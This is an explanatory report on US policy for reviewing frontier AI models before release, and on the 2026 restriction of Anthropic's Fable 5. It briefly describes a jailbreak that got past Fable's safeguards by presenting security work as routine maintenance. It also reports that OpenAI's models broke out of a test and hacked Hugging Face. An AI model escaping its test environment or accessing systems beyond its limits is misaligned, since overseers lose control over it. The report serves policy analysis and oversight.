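# Government Oversight of Frontier AI Model Releases: Why It Is Hard to Design

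## What is government review of an AI model before release?

In a government review before release, a public body examines an AI model before its developer makes it available outside the company. Reviewers look for abilities that people could misuse to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and they test the developer's safeguards against such use. In the United States this review is voluntary. Since June 2026, under Executive Order 14409, the government has asked developers to show it their most capable models for up to thirty days, on terms it has not published. Officials, companies and critics disagree about much of this arrangement, often over what words like "release" and "voluntary" mean.

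### Weights, and why some models can be withdrawn

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft contracts, write software, explain chemistry and look for security holes, so nobody can sort these models into harmless and dangerous by their purpose. The category also changes over time, so a frontier model in spring may be ordinary by the following winter.

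Training a model gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which then determine how the model handles whatever a user gives it. Producing the final weights costs billions of dollars, but they can be copied with a file transfer. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, explains that thieves who obtained the weights could acquire many of the model's abilities without the cost of developing it. They could also run the model without the developer's safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and user checks that limit misuse.

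A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. Users send it text over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the weights. The provider can therefore add a filter overnight, close a customer's account or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and retrain it to drop its safeguards. If a government misjudges a hosted model, it can still have the provider withdraw it, but an order to the developer of an open-weight model would not recover the copies people have already downloaded.

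That difference holds only while the weights stay under the developer's control. According to the Financial Times report, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them (*OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, Reuters in Daily Sabah).

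### What counts as release

A model passes from the laboratory to the public in several steps. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind much of the concern of 2026. It is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, gives dates.

Anthropic took snapshots of the model at various points during training. It also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which it used for some of its risk analysis. Early signs of unusual ability worried the company, so it held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use the model widely, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. This was the first time it had held such a review. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined the model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that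 it would release the model to selected partners but not to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks by then.

In June, Anthropic released a model of this class more widely in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber experts and infrastructure providers. According to The Indian Express, both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 passes some queries on sensitive cyber and biological topics to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has those restrictions lifted in some areas. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with fewer automatic blocks. Changes in access like these may considerably alter what a customer can do with a model, even if its weights stay the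 same.

Any of these moments could count as the release, and the choice affects when a review has to start. The US order counts its thirty days back from the date a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which comes well before a public launch. If Mythos Preview's partners had the model for even two weeks before 7 April, a full thirty-day review would have had to start before Anthropic's own staff were using it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 policy paper, says that developers deploy models on a small scale, have crowdworkers test them and use them internally before any wide launch, and that this blurs the line between development and deployment.

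### Forms of oversight, from weak to strong

Governments can intervene along that path with widely varying force. The last column of the table matters most because public agencies are often slow or short of staff.

| Form | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government about a planned training run or release | The developer | The release goes ahead |
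| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may offer the model for tests | The developer | The release goes ahead, with or without a test |
| Mandatory testing | Submit the model for tests | The developer, unless the law lets a bad result block release | Depends on whether the law makes the developer wait |
| Licensing (preclearance) | Obtain permission first | The government | The model stays unreleased |
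| Restriction after release | Obey an order to limit or withdraw the model | The developer at first, then the government | The model stays available |

Notification is the least demanding form of review, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with it. Companies would tell the government about planned frontier training runs. As the risks grew, they could also have to submit a risk assessment, a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval. According to the paper, sharing a risk assessment should add little burden because companies already make them for their own use. That seems right for the paperwork, but an approval requirement would be a greater burden because companies would also have to wait for a decision.

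Government testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. Before the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after public release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the new arrangement, a company can decline without penalty, The Next Web reports. Neither the companies nor the administration must release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a model did well in review or was never reviewed.

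Mandatory testing would need a statute. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A testing requirement is weaker if the law does not also specify what happens after a bad result.

Licensing has had prominent backers inside and outside the industry, and *Certified Safe* (2024) cites several. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing requirements. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told senators "we need a licensing regime". Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences that would depend on risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting. *Frontier AI Regulation* would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear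 inadequate. It suggests licensing development as well as deployment, since someone could steal or leak a model before it is deployed. Under current US policy, however, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

The US government has also restricted models after release. In June 2026, within days of the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could comply because it hosts the models, but the same order would have achieved very little if the weights had been published.

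A regulator without the staff to review models holds back every release where the law requires a licence, but none where testing is voluntary. Staffing is a problem in the United States. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body (recently renamed CAISSI), as having no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

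A company may also have less freedom to refuse review in practice than it has in law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. That is a critic's description, and no rule prohibits a company from refusing review. But a developer that has watched the government cut off a competitor's product may not feel entirely free to refuse.

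### Classified, or merely unpublished

Part of the US arrangement is classified and part is just unpublished. Classification is a legal status governed by the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and the vulnerabilities of systems. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The severity of that damage determines whether the information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Anyone who wants to see it, including the head of the company whose model is being tested, needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency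 embarrassment or restrain competition, and in cases of significant doubt they must leave it unclassified.

An unpublished document has no such status, so officials can show it to people without clearances. Anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency may have other legal grounds to refuse. The agency can still classify the document after receiving a request, if the document meets the usual tests for classification and a senior official takes charge of the decision.

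The US government has classified the benchmarking process, which includes the tests and threshold the National Security Agency uses to decide whether a model's hacking abilities bring it under the executive order. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* warns that developers will therefore probably have to ask the government whether their own models qualify. Officials briefed a handful of companies in August on the framework for the review itself and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, which doesn't indicate that the framework is classified. CBS News calls it "confidential", presumably meaning private rather than classified.

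### Why governments became concerned in 2026

The immediate cause was Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reported in April that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

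These are a company's claims about its own product, but outsiders can check more of them than usual. The maintainers of the software have patched all of these flaws. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a text that doesn't reveal the finding but will let people confirm later that the company had it in April. Some independent observers accepted the case for caution. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

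Anthropic restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing. It gave the model to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and a few other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, for cybersecurity work only. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

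The Indian Express describes regulators around the world as spooked by Mythos, and The Next Web calls one part of the June order, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, a direct response to the model. Anthropic had been talking to US officials about Mythos, but the company itself decided to hold it back. According to a footnote in the system card, even Anthropic's internal safety policy had not required this. Another developer with the same model could have chosen to sell it to everyone or publish the weights.

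A government that wants a say in the next such decision has to reach a view within weeks, and short reviews miss things. Mythos Preview passed its 24-hour check, but Anthropic reports problems in its own safety processes that it found only after staff had been using the model. Reviewers also test one version with one set of safeguards, and customers may get a different combination. There is no obvious test to run, either. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before sharing the data with the public. Researcher Sayash Kapoor told the AP that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, have no standard safety test even for something as simple as booking a flight. Software maintainers want the same skill that worries reviewers, so holding a model back leaves some flaws unrepaired for longer. Because the benchmark is classified and the framework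 is unpublished, people outside the process have little way to tell a careful approval from a careless one.

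## How does the United States review frontier models now?

US officials have tried two ways of learning about frontier models before release. The first was a legal duty to report, which lasted less than fifteen months. The second is the voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. The order is public, but most of what outsiders know about the review comes from unnamed people familiar with an August briefing and from a lawsuit over the documents.

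### From a duty to report to an offer to test

President Biden imposed the reporting duty on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry for national defence. Companies training very large models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

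A company can work out before training starts whether a model will cross a computing threshold like that, so the rule is easy to apply. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. The 2026 order's threshold depends instead on hacking ability, so nobody can be sure that a model qualifies until someone has built and tested it.

Biden's order did not give the government power to block releases, and government testing was arranged through agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This ended the order's reporting duty, but the testing agreements were separate from the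 order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

By summer 2026, early access extended beyond the two companies that had signed agreements in 2024. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government had also worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Both happened before officials had finished the framework for such reviews.

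The Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reports. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the halt to an instruction from Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House. Value The Markets is a small investment site, and its account needs stronger confirmation.

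### The order Trump declined to sign

In early May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Trump White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful AI models. Fifteen months earlier, Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. Anthropic's Mythos was the main reason for the change. Officials drafted an order that would have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a new model.

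Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that technology executives had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony. He abruptly rejected the draft after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. CBS News reports that Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

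Anonymous White House sources described three camps to Politico. Sacks wanted as little interference as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, which is roughly what the final order provides.

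Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, this time without a ceremony. LaCasse found it almost identical to the May draft, except that it cut the window from 90 days to 30. LaCasse gives no technical reason for the new number, and politics seems to explain it. A window chosen to avoid slowing companies down may not be long enough to test a model properly.

The White House presented the order as limited in scope. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote in a post that PBS quoted, adding that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also approved, mainly because the process is voluntary, but he worried that the order is vague about how officials will choose models for scrutiny.

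### What section 3 provides

The review rests on section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which takes up less than a page in the Federal Register. Three officials had sixty days, until 1 August, to set up the review. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the president's science adviser, the chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST).

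The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and its testing agreements, has only a consulting role. Two of the three lead officials have to work through a security agency, which suits an order about hacking but is much less suited to the wider worries about frontier models. For example, Section 3 does not provide for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Paragraph (a) requires the classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. Read literally, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but somebody also has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it, and the order names nobody else to do so. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate",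 so a company has no right to see its own result.

Paragraph (b) requires the voluntary framework and lists three things developers may do. They may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against hackers and untrustworthy insiders. They may also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The developer initiates each step, and the paragraph gives the NSA no power to demand a model that a company hasn't offered.

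The order does not specify what happens if reviewers find something alarming. Under it, reviewers do not declare a model "safe" or "unsafe", the company has no duty to fix anything, and there is no stated consequence for releasing the model anyway. A company that gives the government a model on day one and releases it on day thirty-one has done everything paragraph (b) calls for, whatever the tests showed.

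Under paragraph (c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This gives companies limited protection because it applies only to "this section". An official can't cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence but can still use powers that come from elsewhere. Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority and denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. Paragraph (c) did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law to restrict two Anthropic models ten days after Trump signed the order.

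### Thirty days before what?

Paragraph (b) counts back from a model's planned release to "other trusted partners," but press accounts often mistakenly count from its public release. Forlini writes that companies have up to 30 days to submit models before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also describes previews before models go to the public.

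Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have it from 1 September. On the mistaken reading, the review would begin on 1 November, a month after the banks and utilities started using the model. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model.

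Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer three days and still act within paragraph (b). The drafters seem to have assumed that every covered model would go to partners before its public release. If a company skipped that stage, the text would give no date to count back from, though officials would presumably count from the public launch.

Officials may themselves be making the timing less clear. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that at the August briefing they encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for the testers, because results from an early version may not hold for the finished one. But a company that waits until its model is nearly finished must either keep its partners waiting during the review or give them access first, which defeats the purpose of the clause.

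### Is the framework classified?

Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking process and doesn't require anyone to publish the framework. In August the White House appeared to regard the framework as unclassified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the framework as neither classified nor public.

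According to that account, the framework was an ordinary government document that officials preferred not to share. Officials, or at least their lawyers, have since changed their position.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group narrowed its request to four kinds of record in mid-September, and the government refused all of them on 30 October.

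Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full, claiming that it could not separate out any part for release. It withheld the framework, one of the 30 records, under three of the Act's exemptions, including Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information. The government claimed in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

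Bot Mutiny is a minor outlet, but it cites the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* independently confirms the refusal. The government now claims in litigation that the framework is at least partly classified, about three months after an official implied it wasn't. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim.

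There are a few ways to reconcile the two positions. Officials may have classified the document after receiving the request, which classification rules allow under certain conditions. The seven pages may include some detail of the secret threshold, although that would not obviously justify withholding all of them. Or the claim may be too broad. Staff showed a draft to companies, took their edits and then presented the final text to a room of industry representatives, which is awkward for the government. None of the accounts of the briefing mention the security clearances that classified material would have required. The phrase "grave damage" is also slightly odd, because the standard for Top Secret is "exceptionally grave damage" and the standard for Secret is "serious damage".

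The other two exemptions don't depend on classification. For Exemption 3, which covers material that another law protects, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, published in November. Exemption 5 protects certain internal deliberations and legal advice. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and called final decisions of this kind "textbook public records".

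Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. The government identified only one, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and withheld it. The draft is dated 24 May, three days after Trump refused to sign the earlier version, and the index describes it as including a discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The signed order cites no particular statute, and Protect Democracy argues that the process has no legal authority at all. A programme that companies can freely ignore may not need much legal authority, so the argument matters more if companies turn out to face consequences for refusing.

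### What the framework reportedly contains

The best-established facts come from the government's index, which lists a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026.

Nearly everything else comes from anonymous sources. On 4 August, White House staff took companies through the text. Forlini's sources say Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, and Mitchell adds Google. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so companies have been relying largely on memory. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

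Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the text changed after the draft circulated.

Axios' sources say the framework defines a covered model as a closed one, meaning that the developer does not release the weights, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. If they are right, this definition differs from the order's, which refers only to cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between closed and open models. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, but the framework would not cover a dangerous open-weight model. The text reportedly states that it is not meant to restrict open models that developers have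 already released. Officials told the companies that they might later extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's sources.

The same sources found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. One person told Axios that the government was basically saying to industry, "you know what I mean". This vagueness may work for the few leading companies, which know roughly where they stand. It is much less useful to companies somewhat below them, though several sources expected the framework not to cover those companies anyway.

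During the review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reports limits on employees' access for the thirty days, but doesn't specify whether they work for the government or the company. Government employees seem more likely, since the order requires protection against insiders when the government has a model. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the company and the government agree on the security terms, and quotes a source who said participants want to be in the government's "good graces".

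A reviewer can test a hosted model over the internet, as a customer would, while the weights stay with the company. But if secure storage means that the government holds a copy of the weights, a spy could steal them from there too. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern, that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems would give attackers another target. It is unclear from the published accounts which kind of access the framework requires.

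The final framework has no process for companies to report incidents to the public, Axios' sources said in September, even though OpenAI had by then confirmed that its models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late July, shortly before officials finished the framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions as the exact review process, what counts as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary. Six weeks later, Axios' sources still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. A White House official replied that work with industry on implementation was continuing. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), a coalition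 of advocacy groups asked Trump the same day to publish the framework.

### How officials have used it

OpenAI provides the clearest public example. In early September Altman told Axios that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for review, and he called the process "productive", CBS News reports. OpenAI had rated Astra at the highest level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale, so it is the sort of model the order was written for. Altman's remark shows that OpenAI took part, but not how long the government had Astra, what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

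The withheld records show more about the choice of partners. Twenty-eight of the thirty are messages the government sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. Bot Mutiny reports that the index describes them as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government withheld them because officials derived the names from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office.

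If that description is accurate, the government receives lists of intended customers and tells the companies which ones it has cleared. Under the order, developers would "collaborate" with the government to select partners. "Cleared" sounds more like permission, although the index doesn't show what would happen to a company that went ahead with an uncleared customer. The first message is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework was complete, which fits Semafor's report that the framework would mirror reviews already under way.

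In September, the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body, until the US government had tested them. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek article from Enikos, relays this from a Politico report that cites two unnamed people, one of them a senior US official. The official called it the policy for every new frontier model and said the White House wanted to secure American systems first.

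Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released only to a group of US organisations, and it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra before release, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI shared the model before the request arrived or whether the policy had exceptions. A company that wants British testing must now weigh it against the risk of annoying the White House, which is a fair amount of pressure for a voluntary process.

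In November the administration replaced Cairncross, who had implemented the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the renamed CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think it might gain some influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

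Trump had also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). It has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the force had adopted its charter. In November its members discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. Such standards could fill one of the gaps in the framework.

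### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord fits on one page and takes a different approach to safety from the June order.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems. An outside auditor also checks the controls. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports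 and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what Trump called self-policing. That is a fair description of who does the checking, but the Accord also covers some things that the June order leaves out, including biological and chemical threats and the behaviour of models during training.

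On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor may have only a month between being hired and the committee's first meeting, and will be auditing standards that the company has just written.

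An auditor of a company's controls checks whether the monitoring runs, whether alerts reach someone who can act on them and whether staff fix what they find. A reviewer under the June order assesses what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. A company with excellent monitoring could therefore pass its audit while training a model with alarming abilities, and an accurate review of those abilities would not show whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved later.

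The timing differs as well. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company. A review that begins thirty days before partners get a model could easily come too late to prevent such an attack, while controls during training might catch it if they work. But an audit of the developer's procedures can't replace testing a model that is about to reach thousands of customers.

The company picks its own auditor, and in Baker Botts' summary the audit reports go to the board, with no mention of the government or the public. This leaves the auditor poorly placed to criticise its client. But the board committee is there to enforce fixes, and the board can order the company to hold back a model, which no government reviewer can do under section 3 of the June order.

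## What happened when the US restricted two models already on sale?

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models, his Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for nearly three weeks. The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the flaw that prompted the restriction. Later that month, OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request.

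### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, which work only in particular cases.

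Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it was an unlikely company to report the problem. It called administration officials about the finding on Thursday evening. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

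An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

According to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, or face criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied until further notice. Lutnick didn't explain why it was necessary. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, and lawyers disagree about whether such laws cover people who only use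 a model over the internet.

Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. But export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Sorting users by company wouldn't have worked either, since an American bank may well employ engineers from India or France. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that they could include researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

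Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., a little over three days after the launch. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Presumably he means that a ban affecting every customer puts more pressure on the government than one affecting only foreigners. He gives no evidence for this, and the difficulty of complying seems enough to explain Anthropic's decision.

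### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also called the restriction reluctant and said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

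Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement of 12 June, saying the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, so it was relying on a report that it believed had prompted the order. It argued that recalling models over findings like this would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones.

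Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only that the model had found flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on June 30, acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. That is more worrying than finding a flaw, and a bit closer to what Sacks described. However, Anthropic says it gave the same task to eight other models and all of them produced the same demonstration. They included Anthropic's much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

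The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity. Anthropic picked her to review the Amazon report, so she was not neutral. The researchers got Fable to do security work it had refused by presenting the work as routine maintenance. Moussouris agreed that the trick was easy and that an attacker could use it, but she thought defenders needed this kind of help from a model. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

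About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the restriction. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it, and the signatories included people from Nvidia, Google and Sophos. They wrote that several other models, some of them Chinese, could review code for flaws in a similar way. They are credible on that point because they use these tools at work, but less credible on the Amazon report, which most of them had presumably not read.

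CAISI examined Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts considered strong. But this is Anthropic's paraphrase of a government view, and the company had a strong incentive to make it sound favourable.

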